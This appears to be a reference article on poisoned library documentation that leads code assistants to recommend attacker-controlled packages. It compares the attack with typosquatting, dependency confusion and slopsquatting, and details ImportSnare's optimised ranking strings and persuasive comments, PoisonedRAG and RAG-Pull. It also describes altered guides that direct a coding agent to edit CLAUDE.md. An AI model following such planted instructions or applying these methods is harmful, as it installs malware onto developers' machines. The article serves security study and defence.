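# Poisoned library documentation that steers code assistants toward attacker-controlled packages

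## From a documentation page to an installed package

Poisoned library documentation is documentation that an attacker has written or altered so that a code assistant (a language-model tool that writes or suggests code) imports, installs or recommends a package the attacker controls. Poisoning documentation this way is a form of software supply-chain attack, in which the attacker targets the outside components a program uses rather than the program's own code. The developer often does not read the page that the assistant reads.

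Suppose a developer wants to accept card payments through Stripe, a payments company, and asks a coding agent for a checkout page in Python. A coding agent is an assistant that can also edit files and run commands. The agent first fetches a Stripe checkout guide from a documentation service. The guide lists the packages to install and shows sample code. The agent then writes a program that imports those packages, and it adds their names to requirements.txt, the file in which Python projects conventionally list the packages they need. The developer or the agent runs pip, Python's standard installer, on that file, and pip downloads and installs the listed packages. If the guide includes an extra package with a plausible purpose, such as securing the checkout, the agent adds it to the file and pip installs it with the rest. The request comes from LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds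 Great*, a March 2026 test of the documentation service Context Hub by Mickey Shmueli, the developer of a competing tool.

### Packages, registries and names

A package here is a versioned archive of code that someone has published for others to install. A dependency is a package that a program needs to run, and packages usually have dependencies of their own. Developers get packages from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary*, all Python developers can publish packages on PyPI as well as download them, and each project there must have a unique name.

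A line in requirements.txt can consist of only a package name, and pip will look up that name and install what it finds. Similarly, according to npm's documentation, an install command with a bare name usually fetches the version tagged "latest". Because names are unique, each one leads to a single project. But anyone can claim an unused name by publishing under it, so a project with "stripe" in its name may have no connection to Stripe.

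In Python, the name used to install a package can differ from the name used to import it. By strong convention they match, but the glossary gives the example of a project called foo whose code a program can import only as bar. An unfamiliar import line therefore doesn't establish which package to install. To find out, a developer has to consult the documentation or ask the assistant, and in this attack both lead to the attacker's package.

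### What runs during installation

The Python Packaging User Guide's *Package Formats* describes two formats on PyPI. A wheel contains exactly the files to be installed, which pip copies into place. A source distribution contains raw source code, from which pip must first build a wheel by calling the build program that the package specifies. *Build procedure*, from the manual of one such program, scikit-build-core, states that unpacking a wheel runs no code, so a publisher who wants code to run at installation has to use a source distribution somewhere in the chain.

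But the publisher chooses the format. When pip finds no wheel, it builds the package from the source distribution, which is why pip's *Secure installs* page warns that pip's default behavior "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". Users can turn on an option that restricts pip to wheels. PyPA, the working group that maintains pip, lists no change to this default among the highlights in its *Announcement* (2026) of pip 26.2. LAP's account says that a package's setup.py file routinely runs with the developer's full permissions, which is true of source distributions that use such a file but not of wheels.

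npm took a different course in 2026. A JavaScript package can carry install scripts, which are pieces of code that run on the user's machine before, during or after installation. Until that year npm ran the install scripts of every dependency automatically. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced the end of this in June, and the new version followed in July. As GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) sets out, npm now runs a dependency's install scripts only if the project explicitly allows them, and it treats the automatic compilation of native code in the same way. It also refuses dependencies that come from Git repositories or remote web addresses unless the user permits them. For a blocked script, the npm documentation describes a silent skip and a list of the skipped packages at the end of the installation. The developer can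 then approve scripts with a command, and npm stores the approvals in the project's package.json file.

By default, pip will still build a package from source and run code in doing so, while npm v12 will not run install scripts without approval. Older versions of npm run them without asking. A coding agent with command-line access could also give the approval itself, unless its permissions prevent it.

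Blocking code from running at installation also leaves a malicious package other ways to run, so install-time defaults mostly affect how soon it can act. A planted package, the attacker-controlled package that a poisoned document names, can run when the developer's program imports it, which the assistant's code does in its first lines. In Python, it can run even without being imported. Bite Code's *What's up Python?* (2026) describes .pth files, a legacy feature that lets an installed package run code every time Python starts, and a new standard that replaces them with a tidier list of functions to call at startup.

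### Why assistants look things up

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, but libraries keep changing after that. Tianchu Chen, of Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, tested a widely used coding model on Python web projects and found that its requirements files almost always listed component versions from 2023 or earlier. Models also call functions that have since been deprecated or never existed, and Chen reports this especially for companies' internal frameworks and little-used packages. Chen's lab distributes a plugin meant to address such faults, but the problem is well known. The usual remedy is to give the model current documentation.

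Retrieved documentation changes which packages an assistant will name. In *ImportSnare*, a study of poisoned code manuals, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) gave two models an unfinished import line for a machine-learning package 100 times each, without documentation. DeepSeek-v3 chose scikit-learn every time and GPT-4o chose it 98 times. A model that recommends only the most popular libraries is unlikely to recommend an unknown malicious one. Ye and colleagues argue that ordinary users seldom came across malicious packages on public registries in the past, and that retrieved documentation lets those packages reach more people.

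Retrieval-augmented code generation is the general name for the technique: a system fetches documents for each request and places them in the model's input, next to the developer's question. In the standard design, the operator first cuts the documentation into segments (Ye and colleagues used a length of 1,024 tokens, a token being a word or part of one). A second, smaller model converts every segment into a vector, a long list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects in similar directions. When a request arrives, the retriever converts it into a vector too and compares it with each stored one, commonly by cosine similarity:

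cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the request's vector, d is the segment's, the numerator is their dot product and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With toy two-number vectors, a request at (3, 4) and a segment at (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while the same request and a segment at (4, −3) score 0. The retriever ranks the segments by score and passes on the top k, where k is a small number the operator sets. Cosine similarity measures how close a segment is to the request in subject. It doesn't account for who wrote the segment or whether it is true, so a false page about Stripe checkouts can score as high as a true one.

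Assistants also get documents in other ways, and the attacker's task depends on the source. For a fixed document store, an operator gathers and indexes documents in advance, often by crawling websites. The attacker has to get a page into the crawl and then outrank the legitimate pages. With live web search, the assistant queries a search engine while it works and reads the results. A new or altered page can then take effect without anyone rebuilding a store, but it has to rank well in the search engine.

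An MCP server supplies tools or documents to an assistant through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between assistants and outside services. A documentation server of this kind can let the agent request a guide by name. In the Stripe test, the developer's request named the Stripe checkout guide, and the agent received it. Because the guide was not selected by similarity score, the attacker's difficulty was getting an altered version accepted into the collection. Context Hub took contributions as proposed changes on GitHub, which a maintainer had to merge.

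### The four steps

A poisoned document is a documentation page or usage example that an attacker has written or altered to change what a code assistant does. For it to end in an installed package, four things have to happen in order:

1. Planting. The attacker gets the document into a place from which the assistant draws.
2. Retrieval. A developer's request causes the system to fetch the document and put it in the model's input.
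3. Adoption. The assistant writes the planted package's name into its output, as an import line, an entry in a requirements file or a recommendation.
4. Installation. The developer or the agent installs the package from the registry.

Each step presupposes the one before it, so the chance that a given request ends in an installation is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(installed) = P(planted) × P(retrieved | planted) × P(adopted | retrieved) × P(installed | adopted)

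The vertical bar means "given that". If the package is malicious and its code runs, the product is also the chance of compromise. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting the document accepted, the system fetches it for 20 percent of relevant requests, the assistant adopts the name in 60 percent of those cases, and installation follows 30 percent of the time. The product is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.018, or 1.8 percent.

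In this invented case, an experiment that gives the poisoned document directly to the assistant and counts import lines would measure 60 percent. An experiment in which the retriever has to find the document would measure 12 percent, because that figure combines retrieval with adoption. Both measurements are sound, but neither is the full product of 1.8 percent. Even perfect adoption would raise that product only to 3 percent.

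An attack can be worthwhile even when the product of the steps' probabilities is small, because the attacker plants the document once and the other steps repeat with every developer who asks. In the invented example, a thousand relevant requests lead to 36 installations on average if the planting succeeds, and to none if it fails.

Measuring how often assistants adopt a planted package does not show how often developers install it. In the Stripe test, nobody could have installed the planted package, since no package of that name existed on PyPI. The test ended with the files that the agent wrote, and LAP argues from standard practice that installation would follow, because developers run pip on a requirements file without much thought. Ye and colleagues also assume the last step. Their hypothetical developer copies the suggested code, tries to run it, gets Python's missing-module error, and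 installs the module by name without ever inspecting it. That sequence is believable, but a developer could also stop and look the name up, and the assumption does not show how many would.

Coding agents narrow the gap between adopting a package and installing it. According to Chen, the agent usually chooses the libraries, writes the requirements file and runs the installation command. Adopting a package therefore almost always means installing it when the user lets the agent do all of this without asking, though the user still has one chance to refuse if the agent must ask before each command.

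### Two kinds of trust

Ye and colleagues trace the attack to a double chain of trust. The model's trust in the document determines whether it adopts the suggested package, and the developer's trust in the model determines whether they install it. The model trusts the document only in the loose sense that it uses what the retriever supplies without establishing who wrote it. The two kinds of trust compound each other because the developer usually judges the answer without seeing what went into it. Ye and colleagues point out that most web-based chat assistants do not show detailed sources by default, so a package name taken from a stranger's page looks the same as one the model learned in training.

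An attacker may register the package before planting the document, or plant the document first, watch whether assistants suggest the name, and only then publish a package under it. Ye and colleagues note that alternating between the two approaches makes the attack harder to defend against. One reason is that a scanner that searches the registry for malicious code has nothing to examine until the package is published, and after that, a check that only confirms the package exists will pass it.

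### Instructions, false facts and insecure code

Prompt injection is an attack that gets a language model to follow instructions its user did not give. It is indirect when the attacker puts those instructions in material the model will read during a task, such as a web page, an e-mail or a library manual, while the user types an innocent request. Ye and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models following instructions without being able to reliably tell the user's instructions from those in other text.

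Some poisoned documentation is indirect prompt injection in this full sense. LAP's altered guides directed the agent to change CLAUDE.md, a file of standing project instructions that the coding agent Claude Code reads, so that later sessions would also require the invented package. But a document can also mislead the model without giving it instructions, just by stating that the library requires a certain companion package. The model then does what the developer asked, but relies on a false claim. LAP's guides did this too, by listing the package among the ordinary installation steps.

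A filter that searches for text addressed to the model may catch an order to rewrite a project file. A false requirement to install a package is much harder for it to detect, because manuals consist largely of instructions, and honest ones also say "install this package first". Ye and colleagues make the related point that filtering out all instructions would make the system much less useful. To expose the false requirement, somebody has to check whether the library's real publisher knows of the package.

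Poisoned documentation can also make an assistant generate insecure code. A doctored example might lead it to write code that skips a certificate check or puts user input directly into a database query. A reviewer or scanning tool can find that weakness in the developer's program, and the attacker still has to find a running copy and exploit it. With a planted package, every line of the generated code may be correct, because the harmful code is on the registry, outside the text under review. The attacker can change it by publishing a new version.

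## Typosquatting, dependency confusion and invented package names

Attackers were getting developers to install the wrong package long before code assistants existed. Anyone can claim an unused name on a public registry, so an attacker can register a name that developers are likely to request and wait for someone to install it. Typosquatting means registering a name close to a popular package's name, to catch developers who misspell it. Dependency confusion means publishing a public package under the name of a company's private one, so that the installer fetches the public package instead. Slopsquatting means registering a package name that language models repeatedly invent. None of these attacks requires poisoned documentation.

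### Typosquatting

Nikolai Tschacher, then a student at the University of Hamburg, tested typosquatting on real developers for his bachelor's thesis and described the results in *typosquatting package managers* (2016). Over several months he uploaded 214 packages to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. He made up some of the names himself, such as coffe-script for coffee-script. Others, such as req7est, came from algorithms that alter a name by a character or so. These accounted for 166 of the 214, according to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*. Some names were not misspellings, such as urllib2. That module came with Python, so nobody needed to install it and nobody had claimed its name on PyPI.

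Each package contained a small program that ran during installation and reported the machine's IP address, operating system and user rights to a university server. Reports arrived from 17,289 distinct IP addresses, 15,221 of them through PyPI. For at least 43.6 percent of all the addresses, the program had run with administrator rights. Some addresses belonged to American government and military networks. The number of IP addresses only roughly indicates the number of machines, but each report came from code that had run, so Tschacher measured real installations, while the later studies of invented names mostly measure only what a model suggests.

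Installations were concentrated in a few packages. The average package had 92, with a standard deviation of 433, while urllib2 alone had 3,929 in almost two weeks, about a fifth of the total. The package with the highest daily rate was bs4, at 366 installations a day. Developers who installed either package typed the name they intended. Programs import the popular library Beautiful Soup as bs4, but its name on PyPI is beautifulsoup4, so a developer can easily mistake bs4 for the package's name. Tschacher's program also collected earlier pip commands from 1,454 hosts. The most frequent wrong names in those commands included git and scikit, which developers would know from other software.

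Tschacher could only guess at the habits that determined how often the names he registered would be installed. He suggested that registries could warn their administrators when somebody registers a name similar to a popular one. They could also check their logs of failed requests for nonexistent names that many people try to install, and block those names.

### Dependency confusion

Many companies keep their own packages on a private registry but also let their installers use a public registry. In 2020 the security researcher Alex Birsan saw a package.json file that PayPal used internally, according to BleepingComputer's report of February 2021. Some of the packages in it did not exist on the public npm registry, and Birsan wondered which copy an installer would choose if a public package had the same name. He collected more private package names from files that companies had exposed on GitHub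 and on their web servers. He then published packages under those names on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, each with a disclaimer and a script that sent back identifying information when it ran.

In many cases the public copy took priority. BleepingComputer reports that for PyPI packages, the higher version number won wherever the package was stored. Naked Security's *How one man silently infiltrated dozens of high-tech networks* (2021) adds that company update scripts generally accepted any package with the right name and almost any higher version number. If a private package was at version 1.4, an attacker could publish version 9.0 under the same name, and the installer would treat it as an update. When a user adds a private registry as an extra source, pip looks in both places and takes the highest version.

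Birsan's packages ran inside more than 35 companies, including Microsoft, Apple, PayPal, Shopify, Netflix, Tesla and Uber. All of them had permitted such tests, either through bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, or through private agreements. Birsan earned more than $130,000. The companies' own tools fetched the wrong packages without any employee mistyping a name, which in his view set the attack apart from typosquatting.

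Companies responded mostly by changing configurations. Microsoft told BleepingComputer that the root cause was "a design flaw (rather than a bug) in package managers" and that only reconfiguration could address it. Microsoft (2021) then changed Azure Artifacts, its service for hosting private packages, so that customers must explicitly allow outside versions of an internal package. It also gave NuGet, its package manager for .NET, a feature that ties each package to a named source. For npm, GitHub's *Avoiding npm substitution attacks* (2021) recommended scopes, prefixes such as @company that only their owner can publish under. pip did not change its behavior. According to Arcjet, which sells security tools, pip's maintainers had closed a report of the problem without a fix because they considered the behavior intended, and attackers exploited it against the machine-learning library PyTorch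 in December 2022.

A scope protects a company only if the company has claimed it on the public registry. Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026) describes a campaign of May 28 and 29, 2026, in which one attacker with three accounts published packages under nine scopes that copied companies' internal ones. Publishing under a scope requires control of it, so the attacker must have controlled those scopes on the public registry. Twenty-six packages carried the version number 100.100.100, to exceed any real internal version. Their install script, which npm at the time still ran without asking, downloaded a program that collected system details and environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. The attacker also listed invented addresses for internal documentation and issue trackers so that the packages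 would look legitimate at a glance. Microsoft advises companies to configure npm so that it fetches packages in internal scopes only from the private registry.

### Slopsquatting

Language models added a new source of wrong names, because the code they write sometimes imports a plausible-sounding package that does not exist. If an attacker registers the name, developers who follow the suggestion install the attacker's package. Bar Lanyado of the security company Lasso documented this in 2023, and one name from that research, huggingface-cli, later appeared in another project's installation instructions. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces the term "slopsquatting" to an April 2025 conversation with Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation about how registries' logs of failed requests could reveal which invented names would be most valuable to an attacker. Tschacher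 had wanted registries to use the same logs as a defense.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, is the largest early measurement of invented package names. The researchers gave 16 models questions from Stack Overflow and tasks that another model had written from the descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Because import lines don't reliably show package names, the researchers extracted install commands from the answers, asked each model which packages its code needed, and then asked it which packages the original task needed. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from lists of all PyPI and npm packages as of January 10, 2024.

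The models gave 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445, or 19.7 percent, were invented, including 205,474 different names. The commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented an average of 5.2 percent of their package names, and the open models 21.7 percent. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 percent, and the best open model, a small one from DeepSeek, had a rate of 13.63 percent. Install commands appeared in only 7 percent of the outputs, so most of the names were answers to a direct question. The rates therefore reflect how assistants answer when a developer asks what to install more than they reflect the code itself.

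An invented name is worth registering only if models produce it again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43 percent of the prompts and never came back for 39 percent. An attacker can therefore find the recurring names by running a prompt several times. Restricting the models to their more probable words did not lower the rate of invention, which suggests that many of these names are among the models' most probable outputs. The test probably overstates how reliably a name would recur for different developers, because it repeated identical prompts and real developers word their requests differently.

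Most invented names (81 percent) were each produced by only one of the models tested. In the Python results, only 13.4 percent were within two character edits of a real package name, and nearly half were six or more edits away, so a filter for misspellings would miss most of them. Another 8.7 percent of the invented Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages. Spracklen and colleagues note that checking whether a name exists stops helping once an attacker has registered it.

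The researchers registered none of the invented names because they thought doing so would mislead users and waste the registry's resources. Dustin Ingram, a director of the Python Software Foundation, had made a similar complaint about Birsan's tests after spending an hour removing the packages from PyPI. Because the researchers didn't register the names, the study measures how often models suggest a nonexistent package but not how many developers would install one.

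### Invented names in 2026

Those models date from 2023 and 2024. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports how five newer models responded to the same prompts in April 2026: DeepSeek V3.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. They invented between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned, about the same rate as the commercial models in the older study. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, did no worse than the others. Churilov took package names from install commands and import lines instead of asking the models for them, so the comparison with the older rates is approximate.

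The finding that all five models had invented the same 127 names drew the most attention. News coverage in July, such as *5 AI Coding Tools Invented the Same 127 Fake Packages* (2026), added that anyone could still register 53 of them. Both figures came from early versions of the paper, which first appeared in May, and Churilov has since replaced the first and dropped the second. For the November 2026 version, Churilov checked every name against the live registries and counted 104 shared names, 88 on PyPI and 16 on npm. Twenty-six of the earlier names were the import names of real packages. There is no new figure for how many of the 104 an outsider could register, because each registry has its own rules for blocking names.

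If all five models invent the same package name, an attacker could register it once and reach users of models from four companies. Of the 104 shared names, 54 are also a single edit away from the name of a real package, so the same registration could catch people who mistype that name. Some of these near matches may be coincidence, because PyPI alone holds about 857,000 names.

During the roughly six months that Churilov's list of shared names was public by mistake, people registered 1 of the 104 names on it and 24 of 2,178 other invented names that had never been public, about 1 percent in each case. At least one of the packages carried malware. The comparison was too small to detect anything less than a rise to about 10 percent, and in most cases Churilov could not tell attackers from researchers reserving a name. Still, the 1 percent rate suggests that attackers register few of the names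 that models invent. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

Small models still invent package names much more often than larger ones. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, including some with fewer than two billion parameters, and found that 24.7 percent of the Python packages they named did not exist. One of the smallest invented almost half of its names. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports 21.7 percent for models that run on a developer's own computer, but that figure counts every name that a classifier flagged. Only half of the flagged names were missing from PyPI, so the share of nonexistent packages was about 11 percent. The other half existed, but the classifier flagged their metadata as suspicious. At least one of them, taskgraph, is a Mozilla project.

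Retrieval reduces how often models invent package names. Spracklen and colleagues built a store of 65,000 short statements, each linking a popular package to a topic it could help with, and added the five most similar statements to every prompt. CodeLlama's rate of invention fell from 26.3 to 13.4 percent, and DeepSeek's from 16.1 to 12.2 percent. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, retrieval cut the average rate from 24.7 to 11.5 percent. Retrieval helps because models tend to use the package names in their prompts, and a poisoned document exploits the same tendency. Spracklen and colleagues drew their statements from the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages, which kept out an attacker's new package, but a store that an operator fills by crawling the web lacks this protection.

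### Who supplies the name

The three older attacks depend on errors that the attacker cannot cause. Tschacher could not make anyone type urllib2, and Birsan could not change how PayPal's installer ranked its sources. A slopsquatter can sample a model to learn which package names it invents, but cannot choose those names or control how often they appear. With a poisoned document, the attacker chooses a package name and supplies it to the assistant, so the attack does not require the assistant to misspell or invent a name.

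| | Typosquatting | Dependency confusion | Slopsquatting | Poisoned documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose error does the attacker exploit? | The developer's, in typing or remembering a name | The company's, in configuring its installer | The model's, in inventing a name | The assistant's and the developer's, in trusting a false page |
| Who chooses the name? | The attacker, from the mistakes people are likely to make | The company that owns the private package | The model | The attacker, from any unused name |
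| Must the name resemble something? | Yes, a popular package or a name people expect to exist | It must match the private name exactly | It must match the invented name exactly | No, though it should sound plausible |
| Does the attacker need write access to a document? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Which check catches it? | Comparing the name with those of popular packages | Restricting internal names to the private registry | Looking the name up before anyone registers it; afterwards, checking the package's age and publisher | Asking whether the library's real publisher knows of the package |

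Because the older attacks depend on other people's errors, defenders can often work out the names in advance. A registry can generate names similar to those of its popular packages, and a company knows the names of its private packages. Researchers can sample models for invented names, as Churilov did before sending the list of shared names to PyPI's security team, whose existing rules already blocked many of them. Defenders can't make such a list for poisoned documentation, because almost any unused name will work. The attacker can pick one that no similarity check would flag. Attackers also have another reason to avoid misspellings, which Ye and colleagues found work poorly on language models.

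Poisoned documentation also lets the attacker choose the victims. A typosquatter reaches whoever mistypes a package name, while a false page about a payments library reaches developers who are building payment systems and may have valuable credentials on their machines.

But the attacker has to get a document accepted somewhere, which takes effort and can fail. The older attacks cost little by comparison, since registration is free and Churilov puts the cost of querying five models with about 40,000 prompts each at roughly $1,160. A poisoned page also leaves evidence, and the maintainers of the documentation can delete it. That stops new developers from reading the page, even if the package is still on the registry.

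The attacks are harder to tell apart when honest documentation contains mistakes. *typosquatting in package managers* (2025) lists copied tutorials, typing errors and language models as sources of misspelled names. Churilov suspects that tutorials using informal package names are one reason different companies' models invent the same names, since the companies train on much of the same public text. In both cases the tutorial's writer meant no harm, and an attacker must still find the mistake before using it.

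Scanning the package for malicious code is a possible check against all four attacks, but a scan done too early can miss the code. SLSA (2024), a project that publishes security standards for software supply chains, notes that a squatter can first publish a faithful copy of the real package and add the malicious code in a later update.

### One package, four routes

An attacker can use all of these methods with a single package. For example, a payments company might have a public library, examplepay, and a public add-on, examplepay-token. Its developers also use a private package, examplepay-tokens, whose name appears in a file that somebody left on GitHub. The attacker registers examplepay-tokens on PyPI with a high version number.

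A developer who adds an "s" by mistake now installs the attacker's package. A build machine at the company also installs it if its installer compares versions across both registries. If models sometimes write the plural when someone asks about payment tokens, developers who follow that suggestion install it too. If they did so in 0.5 percent of relevant requests, 50 out of 10,000 requests would produce the attacker's name, and the attacker could not raise that number.

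Then the attacker gets a documentation service to include a page stating that examplepay requires examplepay-tokens. If assistants fetch the page for 20 percent of requests and adopt the name in 60 percent of those, the same 10,000 requests produce the name about 1,200 times. If developers install the suggested package 30 percent of the time, that makes 360 installations instead of 15. All of these rates are invented, and the gain depends on the service accepting the page.

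Each method also makes the others more convincing. Installations from typing mistakes give the package a download history before the page appears, so a developer who looks it up finds what seems to be an established part of the library. The company can correct its installer, and a model's developer can train it to stop writing the plural, but neither step helps someone whose assistant has read the page. Combining the methods makes discovery more likely, because registries' similarity checks are designed to flag names one letter away from a real package's, a risk the attacker could reduce by relying on the document alone and choosing a name unlike any existing package's.

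## ImportSnare: how poisoned manuals are built to be retrieved and believed

A poisoned page has to influence two models, the retriever that selects it and the assistant that reads it. The September 2025 study by Ye and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong was the first to examine systematically how an attacker could influence both. Their method, ImportSnare, takes a genuine code manual and adds a short string of tokens that raises the manual's rank and a comment that recommends the planted package.

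### What the attacker can do

Ye and colleagues assume that the attacker can add documents to the sources an assistant draws on but can't change existing ones. Adding documents is easy because anyone can post on sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow. In this scenario, the attacker can also publish packages on a registry, but doesn't know what developers will ask and can't access the target models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

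The attacker uses a collection of proxy requests in place of developers' real ones, an openly available retriever in place of the target's, and a small language model on their own machine in place of the assistant. The attack works best when each substitute closely resembles what it replaces.

In the experiments, the proxy questions closely resembled the test questions. Ye and colleagues used 80 percent of each set of programming questions as proxies and kept the rest for testing. No question appeared in both groups, but the groups shared a style and subjects that a real attacker would have to guess. In the main experiments, the attacker and the target system also used the same retriever, gte-base-en-v1.5, and the attack did worse when their retrievers differed. An attacker could use the same retriever as an operator who relies on a well-known public one, but could not easily do so against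 a company that has trained its own.

The attack may also have been easier in the experiments than under the threat model, because the researchers poisoned manuals already in the test database. If the poisoned versions replaced the originals, they didn't have to compete with them for a place in the top few results. An attacker who can only add pages would have to outrank the clean versions.

### Getting the manual retrieved

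The attacker first runs the proxy requests through the local retriever to find manuals worth poisoning, then, for each manual, lists all the proxy requests that retrieve it. A manual on plotting might come up for requests to draw a histogram, label an axis and save a chart. In the experiments, the lists averaged about three requests each.

Next, the attacker looks for a short token sequence that brings the manual closer to all the requests on its list:

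Δ* = argmax over Δ of (1/|Q_D|) × Σ cos(E(D ⊕ Δ), E(q)), summed over every q in Q_D

Here D is the manual, Q_D is its list of proxy requests, |Q_D| is the number of requests, and q is one of them. Δ is a candidate sequence, and D ⊕ Δ is the manual with that sequence inserted. E converts a text into a vector by averaging the vectors of its tokens, and cos is cosine similarity. Δ* is the sequence with the highest average similarity. The sequence must go at the end of a line, and Ye and colleagues set its maximum length at 20 tokens. Averaging over several requests favors a sequence that matches what they have in common, and a real request on the same subject probably shares those features.

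The attacker can't test every sequence, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10^89 sequences of 20 tokens. The attacker also can't improve a sequence by gradually adjusting its tokens, because there are no intermediate values between one word fragment and another.

The attacker uses a gradient to narrow the choice of replacement tokens. The retriever represents each token as a vector, and the gradient shows which change to that vector would raise the similarity score fastest. The attacker shortlists the tokens in the vocabulary whose vectors lie furthest in that direction. The gradient-based estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one, so the attacker then tries each shortlisted token in the manual and computes the actual score.

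This way of choosing replacements comes from HotFlip, a 2017 technique for altering text to mislead a classifier. Ye and colleagues combined it with beam search, which keeps several promising candidates at each step rather than just one. Their search begins with a placeholder sequence at the end of every line of the manual. In each round, it tries replacements throughout each sequence, scores the results and keeps the ten best, whichever lines they are on. The search therefore chooses the tokens and their position together. It runs for 50 rounds by default.

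Suppose a retriever passes on only the top two documents, and a developer's request produces these invented similarity scores:

| Document | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The library's official guide | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A forum answer | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| The attacker's manual | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Before the attack, the manual ranks third and doesn't reach the assistant. The added string raises it to second, so the assistant receives it instead of the forum answer. The attacker doesn't have to outrank the official guide or change anyone else's page, and the attack can work even if the developer's request wasn't one of the proxies.

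### Getting the package adopted

The attacker also adds a comment next to the line that imports the original library. The comment recommends the planted package as a replacement, usually describing it as safer or more stable and able to do everything the original does. Although the comment reads like advice to a developer, Ye and colleagues compare this half of the method to indirect prompt injection.

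ImportSnare uses eight language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3, to write the candidate comments, on the assumption that models more readily accept advice written by models. It then translates the comments into eight languages, which gives about 64 versions for each planted package. The translations are meant to make the attack work on more models and the comments less conspicuous. A reviewer might skip a comment in a language they can't read, but a French comment in an English manual could also attract attention.

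To choose among the versions, the attacker uses the small local model, by default a version of Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters. The attacker gives it the code with one of the comments in place and measures how likely it is to write the planted package's name where a package name belongs:

P(s) = P(l₁ | c, s) × P(l₂ | c, s, l₁) × … × P(lₙ | c, s, l₁, …, lₙ₋₁)

In this formula, s is the comment, c is the surrounding code, and l₁ to lₙ are the n tokens of the planted package's name. Each factor is the probability the model gives to the next token of the name, given the earlier ones. Supplying those earlier tokens instead of letting the model write its own is called teacher forcing. The attacker keeps the comment with the highest product.

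Suppose the package name has three tokens. With one comment, the model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95, for a product of about 0.34. With another, the first probability is 0.10 and the other two are unchanged, so the product is about 0.09 and the attacker keeps the first comment. The products are comparable because every comment promotes the same name, so the number of factors is always the same.

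Ye and colleagues' notation defines these probabilities using the target model's weights, but their attacker can't read those weights, so in practice the probabilities come from the local model. They also use an English comment to fix where the name should appear, although a translated comment might lead the model to put it elsewhere. They accept these inaccuracies because the attacker only needs to identify the best comment, but the best comment for a small model may not be the best for a much larger one.

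### Why the ranking search runs twice

Adding the comment can weaken the ranking string, because the retriever averages over all of a manual's tokens and the comment changes the manual's vector. The string chosen without the comment may no longer be the best one, and Ye and colleagues found that the similarity score could even fall below its starting point. They therefore repeat the ranking search after adding the comment, starting from the existing string and using 25 rounds instead of 50. Running the first search for longer didn't have the same effect, because it still chose a string for a manual without the comment.

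The comment interferes with the ranking more than the ranking string interferes with the assistant's choice of package. One likely reason is that the retriever averages over every token, while the assistant can ignore a meaningless string when it writes code.

### PoisonedRAG and RAG-Pull

Before ImportSnare, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) used one piece of text for retrieval and another for persuasion to attack systems that answer factual questions. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, has a language model write a short passage supporting that answer, and puts some text in front of the passage to get it retrieved. If the attacker can't access the retriever, this text is the question, since no other text is more similar to it. If the attacker can, they use HotFlip to improve the text. The researchers planted five passages per question in a database of about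 2.7 million texts, and the model PaLM 2 gave the false answer to 97 percent of the questions. Planting only the question got the text retrieved every time but produced the false answer for just 3 percent, while planting only the passage produced it for 69 percent. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the method works only if the poisoned texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. In the *PoisonedRAG* experiment, the system retrieved five texts per question, and the five planted ones usually took up every place. ImportSnare's attacker has a harder task because they don't know what the developer will ask.

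In *RAG-PULL*, Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli (2025) inserted invisible Unicode characters that change the vector the retriever computes, unless the retriever discards them. Their search combines and varies sets of insertions over several generations and keeps those that score higher. It uses no gradients, so the attacker only needs to be able to run the retriever. The goal was to get assistants to reproduce vulnerable code, not to name a package. Altering only the planted code, the option closest to ImportSnare, seldom worked. The code reached the top five for at most 17 percent of requests, and in one Java test it never did. Retrieval came close to 100 percent only when the researchers also added invisible characters to the developer's request. A website that offers to improve people's prompts could do this, but ImportSnare's attacker has no access to the request. The search for changes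 to the code ran for only three generations, and Stambolic and colleagues expect a longer one to do better.

### Whether nonsense escapes notice

ImportSnare's ranking string doesn't have to make sense. Ye and colleagues argue that this helps the attacker, because code manuals often contain random-looking text, so readers won't be suspicious of another such string and operators can't reasonably ban them all. They even claim that more nonsensical strings are harder to notice, but they didn't test this on human readers.

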